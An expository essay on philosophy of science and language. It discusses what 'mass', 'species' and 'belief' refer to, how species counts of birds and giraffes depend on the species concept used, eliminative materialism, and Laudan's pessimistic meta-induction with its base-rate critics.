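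The change was slow and inconsistent. According to *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007), physicists were already trying to play down relativistic mass by 1968. *On the Use of Relativistic Mass in Various Published Works* describes a textbook whose fourth edition stated that a particle's mass is independent of its motion and then, two pages later, that mass varies with speed. The publishers had removed the second statement by the fifth edition. Relativistic mass remained common in popular books, as *On the Abuse and Use of Relativistic Mass* reports, and some physicists still defended it. *What is mass?* argues for preferring it to rest mass, and Amusia (2013), in *Does the body's mass depend upon its speed?*, calls the choice "a matter of taste and convenience".

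Rivadulla thinks this retreat undermines Field's argument. If relativity needs only one mass, the same for all observers, then Newton's word had only one thing to refer to, and Field was misled by a superfluous term. But physicists have given up only the name "relativistic mass". The quantity is total energy divided by c², and they still use total energy all the time. The new vocabulary makes Field's view sound less natural, since few people would say Newton was partly referring to energy. Yet under either name, the quantity adds up over parts and gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity.

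Even if later usage can settle what a word meant, as Jackman holds, this change would not settle what "mass" meant, because physicists made it for convenience. Both sides agreed about every measurement and equation, and they argued mainly about which word would confuse students least.

When someone asks for the mass of a fast particle, how they intend to use the number matters more than what it is called. If the particle has a rest mass of 1 unit and is moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, a physicist today will say that its mass is 1, which is the right figure for identifying the particle. But someone who still reasons as Newton did, and wants to know how hard it will be to bend the particle's path with a magnet, needs 1.25.

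## How many species are there if "species" has several meanings?

Unlike Newton with "mass", a biologist counting species knows that the word has rival meanings. In 1997 Richard Mayden listed more than twenty definitions that biologists had proposed. Most of them resemble one of these four:

- **Interbreeding.** A species is a group of populations that breed with one another in nature but not with other groups. Ernst Mayr made this definition famous in 1942, and biologists call it the *biological species concept*.
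- **Phylogenetic.** A species is the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can reliably tell apart from other groups by some inherited feature.
- **Ecological.** A species is a lineage with its own niche, meaning its own way of getting food, shelter and whatever else it needs.
- **Morphological.** A species is a group of organisms with the same bodily form. Biologists who study fossils often have nothing else to go on.

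For the robins and blackbirds in a garden, all four meanings give the same answer. They give different answers for some other familiar organisms. Bur oaks and swamp white oaks exchange genes but keep their own shapes and habitats, so they could be one species or two. Britain's most common bats look so alike that zoologists counted them as a single species until the 1990s. Zoologists then noticed that some call at about 45 kilohertz and others at about 55, and that the two kinds don't interbreed.

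### Rings, clones and bacteria

Greenish warblers live in a ring of forests around the Tibetan Plateau. Each population breeds with its neighbours, and the birds' songs and plumage change gradually along the chain. The two ends of the chain overlap in Siberia. Under the interbreeding definition, the western and eastern birds ought to be two species because they rarely interbreed there, but they also ought to be one because a chain of interbreeding populations connects them.

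More data would not remove this conflict, because a relation can sort things into separate groups only if it is *transitive*. This means that if A has the relation to B, and B has it to C, then A has it to C. "Interbreeds with" is not transitive, unlike "has the same mother as".

The warblers are a less clear-cut example than textbooks suggest. In 2014 Miguel Alcaide, Darren Irwin and colleagues found genetic evidence that the chain had broken in the past and that the two Siberian forms had occasionally interbred. The Ensatina salamanders around California's Central Valley are a similar case. Taxonomists usually treat them as one species with seven subspecies, but in the south a blotched form and a plain one live side by side and seldom hybridize.

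A more common difficulty is that some populations never meet, so nobody can observe whether they would interbreed. *New perspectives on the nature of species* gives this as a reason to prefer the phylogenetic concept, since biologists can compare the features of two populations wherever they live.

The interbreeding concept doesn't work for organisms that reproduce without sex, such as bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals found in ponds and damp moss. Nobody has found a male, and the females' eggs develop without fertilization. If a species has to be a group that interbreeds, bdelloids either belong to no species or are each a separate species. Zoologists have nevertheless named hundreds of bdelloid species, mostly by shape. The phylogenetic concept applies to bdelloids, but it could produce far too many species, because a mutation that a clone passes on might be enough to make its descendants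 count as a separate species.

Bacteria also reproduce without sex, but they pick up genes from other bacteria, including distant relatives. Different genes in one cell can therefore have different family trees, which makes it hard to define a species by ancestry. In 2002 Rodney Welch and colleagues compared three strains of *Escherichia coli* and found that only about 39 per cent of their combined set of proteins occurred in all three. Microbiologists often put two bacteria in the same species if the DNA they share is at least about 95 per cent identical, a standard that would also put humans and chimpanzees in one species.

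### Nine thousand kinds of bird or eighteen thousand

In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (2004), Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues compared existing classifications of the same groups of organisms under a phylogenetic species concept and under another concept. The phylogenetic classifications had 48 per cent more species, with smaller populations and ranges.

Splitting a species can change which species count as threatened, because each new species has a smaller population. On the IUCN's Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, one route to the category "vulnerable" requires fewer than 10,000 adults and a continuing decline. A declining antelope species with 15,000 adults has too many to qualify this way. If taxonomists split it into two species of 7,500 adults each, both might qualify, even though the total number of antelopes hasn't changed. *Implications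 of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* warns that such splitting greatly increases the number of species that meet the Red List's criteria.

Counting bird species by the phylogenetic concept instead of the interbreeding concept roughly doubles the total. Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, started from a standard list of 9,159 species based on the interbreeding concept. They drew 200 at random and examined museum specimens of each, looking for populations that differed in at least one clear-cut feature, such as plumage pattern. They ignored differences of degree, such as a slightly darker shade. On average, each traditional species contained 1.97 phylogenetic ones, which implies about 18,000 species worldwide (95 per cent confidence interval 15,845 to 20,470). Published DNA studies of 437 species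 gave a higher average of 2.4, or about 22,000 species, but geneticists tend to study birds they already suspect of varying from place to place.

The change of concept made no difference to 59 per cent of the traditional bird species, which each contained only one phylogenetic species. The new concept also did not determine the total by itself. Three of the authors each examined a third of the sample, and they found averages of 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48 phylogenetic species per traditional species. Barrowclough and colleagues regard this as good agreement because the differences were not statistically significant. But with fewer than 70 species each, their test could easily have missed a real difference. Applied to the whole list, the lowest average would give about 15,200 species and the highest about 22,700.

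Some biologists call increases like this "taxonomic inflation". Barrowclough and colleagues reply that the higher figure is more accurate and that the traditional list underestimates the diversity of birds. But "underestimates" is the wrong word, because the new total is mainly a count in a smaller unit. The specimens were already in museum drawers, so ornithologists had not overlooked 9,000 kinds of bird. The smaller unit is useful for studying where birds evolved, which requires groups with separate histories. Traditional subspecies are a poor substitute, because only about half of them were distinct enough to count.

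### One concept or many?

Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that biologists should keep several species concepts. Biologists ask different questions, some about ancestry and others about how organisms are built and behave now, and no single way of grouping organisms suits them all. Malaria control shows the appeal of this view. Parts of Europe had many mosquitoes of the kind then called *Anopheles maculipennis* but little or no malaria. Researchers found that the name covered several species that look almost identical as adults, only some of which spread the disease to people. Anyone draining marshes to prevent malaria needed to know which mosquitoes interbred, and could learn little about that from their appearance.

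John Dupré extends pluralism beyond science. In his view, cooks, gardeners and timber merchants also have legitimate ways of classifying living things. He calls this view "promiscuous realism". It is realist because the similarities that each group of people picks out exist whether or not anyone is interested in them.

An obvious objection to pluralism is that it allows any classification at all. Kitcher can answer that a species concept is acceptable only if it helps biologists explain something. Dupré has a harder time answering the objection, though he can say that a classification fails if it doesn't serve the purpose people have for it.

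Marc Ereshefsky agrees with the pluralists that there are several kinds of species, but in 1992 he concluded that biologists should stop using the word "species". He argued that interbreeding, ecological and phylogenetic groups have too little in common to share a name, and proposed calling them "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies". His case is most persuasive for worldwide totals, which combine different units when they add birds classified by interbreeding to bacteria classified by DNA similarity. *Does biogeography need species* similarly argues that the species in the global inventory are not equivalent units, which causes problems when researchers analyse them.

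The same paper treats "species" as an important idea for ecologists studying which organisms live together in one place. This counts against dropping the word everywhere. Most organisms in any one place breed only with their own kind, so a birdwatcher listing the species in a wood would gain nothing by calling them "biospecies".

Kevin de Queiroz thinks the disagreement is mostly about evidence. In his view, nearly all biologists already share one concept, on which a species is a population, or a connected set of populations, that is evolving separately from others. When one lineage splits into two, the branches gradually diverge. They may come to look different, live differently or lose the ability to interbreed, in any order. Each rival definition takes one of these changes as the mark of a species. Biologists therefore agree on how many species there are before the first change and after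 the last, but disagree in between.

De Queiroz's concept explains very well why the definitions usually agree and why they conflict over organisms that have only partly separated, but it doesn't tell us how many species those organisms form. It requires separate evolution, but mice isolated on an island for ten years are evolving separately in some sense, and few biologists would call them a new species. Bacteria are also difficult for the concept because their genes move between lineages. Ereshefsky can also reply that interbreeding holds some lineages together and similar ecological pressures hold others together, so calling them all "lineages" hides a real difference. De Queiroz is probably right about most animals, but someone who accepts his view still has to decide how much separation makes a new species.

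Neither side thinks that "species" is an empty word like "phlogiston". Biologists can point to interbreeding, diagnosable and ecological groups, and they use all three today. If they know why someone wants a count, they can often choose a concept and give a true answer. A chemist could not do the same for the person who asked in 1780 how much phlogiston charcoal contains, whatever that person's purpose. We don't need Field's partial reference to describe how a biologist with one concept in mind uses "species", because her word refers fully to the groups she means. Partial reference may still describe a child's use of the word, if the child has never heard that there is more than one kind of species.

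### How many species of giraffe are there?

Until recently most zoologists followed Anne Dagg's 1971 classification of giraffes as one species with nine subspecies. A 2016 genetic analysis divided them into four species. In August 2025 the IUCN's specialist group adopted that number after reviewing genetic, anatomical and geographical evidence together, so its count does not come from any one of the definitions above.

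Even if we define species only by interbreeding, the number is unclear. According to a study in the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's library, reticulated and Rothschild's giraffes readily hybridize in zoos but remain distinct in Kenya, where their ranges meet. They are one species if the ability to interbreed is enough, but probably two if members of a species must also interbreed in the wild.

Suppose a conservation officer asks how many species there are because she has to decide which herds to protect. A good answer would be:

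The IUCN's specialists now recognize four species of giraffe: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern. But the species list alone isn't enough for conservation planning, because some of the populations most at risk are subspecies.

The second sentence matters because totals can hide declines in some populations. When the Red List treated all giraffes as one species, it rated them vulnerable. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* explains that healthy southern herds had hidden steep declines elsewhere. Dividing giraffes into four species helps, but a total for one species can still hide declines within it. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Report on the Implementation of the Concerted Action for the Giraffe* (2025) lists three subspecies of northern giraffe. In 2018 the Red List rated two of them, the Kordofan and the Nubian, as critically endangered, and the West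 African giraffe as vulnerable.

The officer also can't copy old ratings into the new classification. Rothschild's giraffe was rated near threatened in 2018, but taxonomists have since merged it with the critically endangered Nubian giraffe, so somebody has to assess the combined group again. The Foundation's report estimates a total of about 140,000 giraffes, with the southern species increasing markedly and the other three stable or slowly increasing.

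A systematist, who studies how organisms are related, might ask the same question because she wants to reconstruct how giraffes evolved. For her, "four" leaves out what she most needs to know. A better answer would be:

Researchers using genetic methods have counted anywhere from two to six species of giraffe. The main choice is between three and four, depending on whether you count the reticulated giraffe as separate from the northern giraffe.

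Petzold and Hassanin, who preferred three species, combined those two. The systematist can use either number if she states her criterion and the populations she sampled, so that a colleague with a different criterion can recount.

The two answers are compatible, although one gives a single number and the other a range. The officer needs a classification that other agencies share, and the systematist needs to know how well the evidence supports it. Someone answering a pub quiz should say "four". But if someone asks how many species there *really* are, assuming that nature determines a single number, the reply should correct that assumption, because it is false whatever the purpose of the question.

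### When a law uses the word

Lawmakers who want to protect "species" can't leave every official to choose a meaning. The US Endangered Species Act avoids part of the problem by counting subspecies, and distinct populations of vertebrates, as "species" too. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024) recognized four species of giraffe but proposed seven listings. The agency would list the three northern subspecies as "endangered species", and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as "threatened species". It would also treat both southern subspecies as threatened because they look so much like the others, although they are not at enough risk to qualify on their own. The agency asked the public whether it should list giraffes by species or by subspecies.

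Barrowclough and colleagues note that the law in most other countries protects only whole species. The Act already covers subspecies, so promoting one to a full species changes less in the United States than in those countries.

Splitting a species can draw attention to its rarer populations, but it can also weaken the case for protecting the more common ones. In November 2025 several African countries asked the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, to lift its controls on giraffes from eight southern countries. According to Robin des Bois' *Review of Saturday, November 29, 2025* (2025), they argued that these giraffes were a separate species, the southern giraffe, that was doing well. Senegal and Benin objected to having different rules for different countries, and the Mail & Guardian reports that the parties voted the proposal down.

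Reclassification can also cause legal problems by changing what a scientific name means. *Giraffa camelopardalis* used to cover all giraffes, but under the new classification it covers only the northern giraffe. If a treaty protects "*Giraffa camelopardalis*" and officials adopt the new classification, most of the world's giraffes could lose protection without a vote.

The Convention on Migratory Species (CMS) deals with this by adopting standard references, published lists that fix what each name covers for the treaty's purposes. CMS's *Taxonomy and Nomenclature* (2026) warns that efforts to protect a species can suffer if countries disagree about which animals its name includes. CITES also uses a standard reference, and at the time of the vote it still recognized only one giraffe species. A customs officer could therefore correctly write "*Giraffa camelopardalis*" on the permit for a southern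 giraffe, while a museum curator following the IUCN's classification would have to label the same animal *Giraffa giraffa*.

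## Would "belief" and "desire" survive a complete neuroscience?

Biologists have several good candidates for what "species" refers to, but Paul Churchland thinks neuroscientists may end up with none for "belief" or "desire". His position is *eliminative materialism*, the view that the mental states of common sense do not exist and have no place in a finished science of the mind. William Lycan says that nobody accepts this view without qualification, and that its best-known defenders endorse it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

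### Common sense as a theory

We explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want. Churchland argues that such explanations rely on rough laws that everyone uses and hardly anyone states, for example:

- Someone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case.
- Someone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe that q, unless they are confused or distracted.

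He compares these laws to those of physics. "Has a mass of 5 kg" contains a number, so physicists can use arithmetic to work out how much a force will accelerate a body. Similarly, "believes that Tom is tall" contains a proposition, so we can use logic to work out what else the person will believe. Philosophers call states like belief *propositional attitudes*, and the common-sense laws about them *folk psychology*. If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false. Feeling certain that we have beliefs would not show that it is true, since people once felt just as certain that they could see the heavens turning.

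Churchland has three complaints about folk psychology. First, it tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also can't explain how babies learn, because it treats learning as storing and handling propositions, which a baby has to learn to do. Second, it has stagnated. People once explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them, and have since restricted such explanations to people and the higher animals, but we are hardly better at explaining each other than Sophocles was. Third, the sciences from particle physics to neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and beliefs have no visible place in it. Churchland compares folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. He concludes only that it is a serious candidate for elimination.

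The first complaint is the weakest. A theory of tides can be true without explaining earthquakes, and nobody introduced beliefs to explain sleep. The second seems weaker now than it did in 1981. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it. Most three-year-olds say he will look where the chocolate is now, while older children say he will look where he left it. Psychologists discovered this difference, which was unknown in Sophocles' time, by asking about beliefs. Stephen Stich, who had made his own case against belief in a 1983 book, later conceded in *Replies to Critics* that several flourishing branches of psychology seem to rely on beliefs and desires. He added that they may turn out to be using a different notion under the same name.

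Churchland's third complaint is more serious. The usual reply is that "belief" names a role, so a state of any physical make-up could be a belief if it had the right causes and effects. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have saved his theory the same way. The alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. A defender could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just means being shiny and easy to melt, and no discovery about atoms could then have refuted the theory. The comparison shows that calling something a role does not make it a useful category, but it doesn't show that belief is a useless one.

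### A network without separate beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) proposed a specific feature of beliefs that neuroscientists would fail to find, which Churchland had not done. The paper calls this feature *propositional modularity*. People ordinarily assume that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and that one belief can cause something while the others play no part. They also assume that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. To see how one belief might act without another, suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service,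 and he concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

They then trained a small neural network that seemed to have nothing of the kind. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave it sixteen encoded statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", and adjusted the strengths of its connections until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

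The network stored all this in 73 numbers, counting the connection strengths and an adjustable bias on each hidden and output unit. No group of these numbers held the information that dogs have fur. The code for "Dogs have fur" switched on eight input units, and the code for "Dogs have paws" switched on six of those eight, so the two statements used most of the same connections. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the differences from the first were scattered throughout the network. It seemed to make no sense to ask whether the stored fact about fur had helped produce the answer about paws.

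They concluded only that if human memory works like this, then nothing in the head is a belief as common sense conceives it. They did not argue that it does, and an obvious difference is that Henry can learn where the keys are from one sentence, without retraining on everything else he knows. They also admitted that a hidden way of storing each statement separately would seriously undermine their argument.

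Experiments on mice suggest that memories can be separable in the brain even when they share neurons. In 2018 Kareem Abdou, Kaoru Inokuchi and colleagues taught mice to fear two sounds, and found that the two memories shared many of the same neurons. Weakening only the connections specific to one memory stopped the mice from recalling it but left the other intact. A mouse's fear of a tone is very different from Clouseau's belief about a train, but the small network seemed to lack this kind of separability.

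It is also unclear whether common sense requires so much. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for an ambulance would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. This test doesn't require each belief to be a separate part of the brain. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when a person has a second reason that would have led to the same result. Even if Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train, he might have reached his conclusion without it by remembering the hotel. The objection is right about such cases, but if folk psychology had to give them up, it would be corrected on one point, which is much less than giving up the concept of belief.

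### Beliefs as patterns

Folk psychology predicts behavior extremely well. Two people who agree by phone to meet at a station next Tuesday usually both turn up, and no neuroscientist could have predicted it from scans of their brains. This success shows that folk psychology tracks some regularity in the world. It does not by itself show that beliefs exist, because phlogiston chemists could also predict which substances would turn a calx back into metal. But Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the regularity folk psychology tracks is all that beliefs need to be.

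Daniel Dennett explains what makes a pattern real with a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. The dots form black and white stripes, except that a few are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead send the rule for the stripes and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits can identify any dot, so if nine are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if no one has noticed the pattern. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists.

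Saying what someone believes and wants briefly describes a huge amount of their behaviour, with some errors. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed something real.

On this view the small network does not threaten belief, because beliefs do not have to be separate things in the head. Dennett agrees with Churchland that neuroscience could in principle predict behaviour more accurately, but doubts that anyone would give up folk psychology for such a cumbersome method. He calls Churchland's expectation of a clearly better pattern a hunch, which is fair, but ease of use is a better reason to keep a way of talking than to think it true. Most people would also deny that a lifelike radio-controlled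 puppet has beliefs, however well its behaviour fits the pattern, which suggests that inner causes matter too.

Dennett also accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of two rival interpretations describes a person's real beliefs, a claim many people will find harder to accept. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella, and over the years their predictions are equally good. Brown's scheme predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. So even if "belief" refers to something, some questions about what a person believes may have no determinate answer.

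### Can anyone believe that there are no beliefs?

The most popular objection to eliminative materialism is that stating the view refutes it. According to this objection, a string of sounds means something only if the speaker uses it to express a belief. So if there are no beliefs, the sentence "There are no beliefs" is meaningless and can't be true.

Paul Churchland replies that the objection assumes a theory of meaning based on beliefs, which an eliminativist will reject along with beliefs. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing vital spirit. Someone who denied this could have been told that, if he was right, he had no vital spirit, so he was dead and his words meant nothing. That argument is unfair because it assumes the theory he is disputing.

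This answers the charge of contradiction, and Tümkaya, reviewing the usual criticisms of the Churchlands, also concludes that eliminative materialism survives most of them. But the parallel with vital spirit makes eliminativism look stronger than it is. Biologists can now explain in detail what keeps a body alive without vital spirit, whereas eliminativists have no comparable account of what makes a noise an assertion if the speaker has no beliefs or intentions. They have shown that their thesis could be true, but they still have to explain what they are doing when they put it forward.

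### The same neuroscience, two conclusions

Suppose that neuroscience is complete and everyone agrees that common sense was badly wrong about beliefs. It still doesn't follow that there are none. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, show that the conclusion depends on which theory of reference we add:

- On a description theory, "belief" refers to nothing, because nothing has most of the properties that folk psychology gives to beliefs. So there are no beliefs.
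- On a causal theory, which Lycan favours, "belief" still refers to some inner state, though one with few of the expected properties. So beliefs exist but are not what we thought.

Both arguments also need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. The two theories disagree about what "belief" refers to, so at most one of them can make this principle true, obvious as it sounds. Bishop and Stich complain that each side assumes its own theory makes it true, and that nobody has tried to prove this.

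In 1990 Stich and his co-authors hoped for a theory of reference somewhere between the two. They objected that Lycan's view would let us say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich decided that no account of reference is correct for badly mistaken theories. He thinks that a theory of reference describes the unspoken rules behind our judgements about what words refer to, and that these rules developed for everyday cases. If we imagine the claims of a theory we accept failing one after another, we reach a point where most of us can't say whether its words still refer. So if folk psychology is as wrong as Churchland suspects, "There are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

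Stich admitted that he lacked the data to prove this. People later gave contradictory answers about the catoblepas, which fits his suspicion, though "belief", unlike "catoblepas", is a word they use every day. He also argued that even a definite answer would be of little interest, because reference is just one of many possible ways of pairing words with things. This seems right for a neuroscientist, since no prediction depends on the answer. It is less convincing for ordinary listeners. They would probably stop trusting everything they had said about each other's beliefs if they heard that beliefs don't exist, but only some of it if they heard that beliefs are unlike what they had supposed.

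### What has happened to other mental categories

A *cognitive ontology* is a list of the mental kinds that psychologists and neuroscientists should recognize. So far, research has split everyday mental kinds into narrower ones more often than it has eliminated them.

Memory is the clearest case of an everyday mental concept that neuroscience has split. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who afterwards could hardly form new memories of events. Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better at this over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. "Memory" therefore covers at least two abilities that depend on different parts of the brain.

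"Emotion" may also turn out to name several different kinds of state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths argues that the word covers automatic reactions such as fear, more thoughtful states such as jealousy, and states shaped largely by culture, and that these almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms. Fear itself may be more than one thing. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues studied three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One was known for showing no fear of snakes or horror films, but all three panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide.

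Edouard Machery makes a similar case about concepts. He argues that a person's knowledge of dogs includes a summary of the typical dog, memories of particular dogs and a rough theory of why dogs behave as they do, and that psychologists should stop calling all three "concepts". His critics can answer that these are parts of a single concept. The evidence about desire is more direct. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats without dopamine would not eat, but still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar. An animal can therefore like something without wanting it.

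Brain scans give a rougher picture, because most regions take part in many tasks. In 2006 Russell Poldrack calculated that if the chance that someone is doing a language task starts at 50 per cent, seeing activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in speech, raises it only to 69 per cent. In 2021 Elizabeth Beam and colleagues had a program group mental functions using the words and brain locations in nearly 20,000 imaging articles. Its groups predicted the results of further articles better than experts' categories did. That counts against where the experts drew the boundaries between functions, but the program built its groups from the same psychological vocabulary, so it could hardly have discovered that the whole vocabulary refers to nothing.

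Researchers have scanned people while they judged statements true or false, but most of a person's beliefs are not in use at any given moment. Ramsey and colleagues point out that you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you hadn't thought about it today. If "belief" does turn out to cover more than one kind of state, one kind may underlie what people sincerely say and another may guide their actions. The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who say that it is safe but tremble as they step onto it. It would be better to report both what such visitors say and how they react than to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they believe the walkway is safe.

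These cases differ from that of demons, which turned out not to exist. Molaison had lost one kind of memory and kept another, and both kinds are real. On present evidence, "belief" is more likely to turn out too coarse for science, like "weed", than to refer to nothing.

### Asking without beliefs

A chemist who rejects phlogiston can still describe what someone in 1780 was doing when he asked how much of it charcoal contained. The asker believed that charcoal contained a certain substance, and he wanted to know how much. If we give up beliefs and desires, we can no longer describe him this way. On the usual accounts, asking a sincere question means wanting to know the answer, and asserting something means presenting it as what one believes. Deference is a kind of intention, and a presupposition is something speakers take for granted.

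A corrective answer is therefore much stranger here than in chemistry. Telling someone "There is no phlogiston" corrects a false belief about charcoal, but telling them "There are no beliefs" implies that they had no false belief to correct and did not want to know anything. Churchland expects a mature neuroscience to replace these concepts, and imagines people adopting a new kind of language whose expressions are neither true nor false. Until someone works out such a replacement, an answerer has to use the existing concepts to say what makes one reply to a question better than another.

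It is easier to avoid the word "belief" in a single answer. Someone asked whether a friend believes the shop is open could say that she will walk there if she runs out of milk. But if she owes the shopkeeper money, the same belief may keep her at home. To say when she will go, the speaker has to mention what she wants and what else she believes.

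## Should we expect today's scientific terms to fail as well?

Churchland expects the terms of neuroscience to replace "belief" and "desire". But chemists once trusted "phlogiston" much as neuroscientists now trust "synapse", so today's scientific terms might fail too. Leo Tolstoy raised a similar doubt in 1893, when writers in Paris were arguing about whether science was bankrupt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected later generations to regard some of the science of his day as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that pessimists had been wrong too. In 1823 two scientists had said that almost certainly nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin.

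In 1978, the philosopher Hilary Putnam restated this worry in terms of reference. If no term that scientists used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, he wrote, "it will turn out that no term used now" refers either, except perhaps terms for observable things. This is a version of the *pessimistic meta-induction*, the argument that since scientists gave up most successful past theories, they will probably give up today's successful ones too. Putnam thought the conclusion disastrous, and the causal theory of reference offered a way to block it.

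### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the history. He was attacking the *no-miracles argument*, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Physicists have predicted the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion, for example, and it is hard to believe that they did so with a theory that is wrong about electrons. Laudan answered with twelve theories that he considered successful in their day, although he thought their central terms referred to nothing:

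- **Astronomy and mechanics:** the crystalline spheres that carried the planets, and circular inertia
- **Medicine and biology:** the bodily humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation
- **Chemistry and heat:** phlogiston, caloric and the vibratory theory of heat
- **Electricity and light:** the effluvia of static electricity, the electromagnetic ether and the optical ether
- **Geology:** catastrophes that included Noah's flood

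Laudan also claimed that for every successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms don't. He did not count them, and his twelve examples can't establish that ratio.

Some of the examples are also stronger than others. Humoral medicine had little success by modern standards, but the optical ether is a strong example. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other unobserved thing in physics.

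Laudan also described geologists before the 1960s who were very successful while denying that continents move. Their theory failed, but "continent", like "atom", kept its referent. *Discarded theories* (2019) argues that scientists are likely to discard most theories eventually, because every theory is partial and new research interests lead scientists to phenomena it doesn't fit. Even if that is right, most scientific words could still refer to something.

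### An induction or a counterexample?

Some philosophers read Laudan as making an induction from past theories to present ones. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff repeats Jarrett Leplin's objection that the simplest version of this induction undermines itself. Its premise that past theories were false depends on today's theories, but its conclusion is that today's theories are probably false as well.

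Others read him as showing that success is no sign of truth. On this reading, we suppose for the sake of argument that today's successful theories are true. Then the theories on the list must be false, because they conflict with today's. But they succeeded too, so success gives us no reason to think today's theories are true.

Fresnel's ether theory alone would refute the claim that every successful theory is true, but most realists claim only that successful theories are usually true. To refute that, Laudan would need to show how often false theories succeed. His list of twelve successful theories can't show this because it leaves out all the false theories that failed.

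Suppose that there are 1,000 theories, of which 900 are false and 100 true. If 5 per cent of the false ones succeed, that makes 45 false successes. If 95 per cent of the true ones succeed, that makes 95 true successes. A historian could fill a long list with the 45, yet 68 per cent of the successful theories are true. The result depends heavily on how many theories were true to begin with:

| True theories out of 1,000 | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successes that are true |
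|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 9 | about 9 | about 50 | 15% |

In the last row, successful false theories outnumber successful true ones by nearly six to one, as Laudan supposed, even though success is as good a test of truth as in the other rows. Peter Lewis used this point in 2001 to argue that the pessimistic induction commits the *base-rate fallacy*, which is to ignore how common something is when interpreting a test for it.

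Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, point out that the no-miracles argument has the same fault, since it also ignores how many theories are true. They compare it to testing for a rare disease. A doctor who is unsure about a positive result can wait for symptoms, but a true theory never shows any further sign that it is true. They therefore recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" ones about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos.

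*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This restriction helps if well-established theories have passed tests that a false theory would probably fail. But then the case for each theory rests mostly on the evidence for that theory, which is close to what Magnus and Callender recommend.

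### Better samples

Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so a random sample should be fairer. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched two Oxford science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science, then drew 40 theoretical posits at random from the 1,046 results. Mizrahi classed 32 as accepted, five as debated and only three, including the ether, as abandoned.

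But science dictionaries mostly explain terms in current use. A chemistry dictionary from 1780 would have produced an equally optimistic result, with phlogiston among the accepted posits. The 32 accepted posits also aren't independent, since "atom", "ion", "isotope" and "molecular orbital" would mostly be kept or abandoned together. And some of the sorting is doubtful. Mizrahi counted jumping genes as debated, but biologists have accepted them for decades.

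Fahrbach (2009) objects in *How the growth of science ends theory change* that Laudan's examples are too old. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5 per cent of all the scientific work done to date. At least 80 per cent of that work dates from after 1950, and Fahrbach argues that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable since then.

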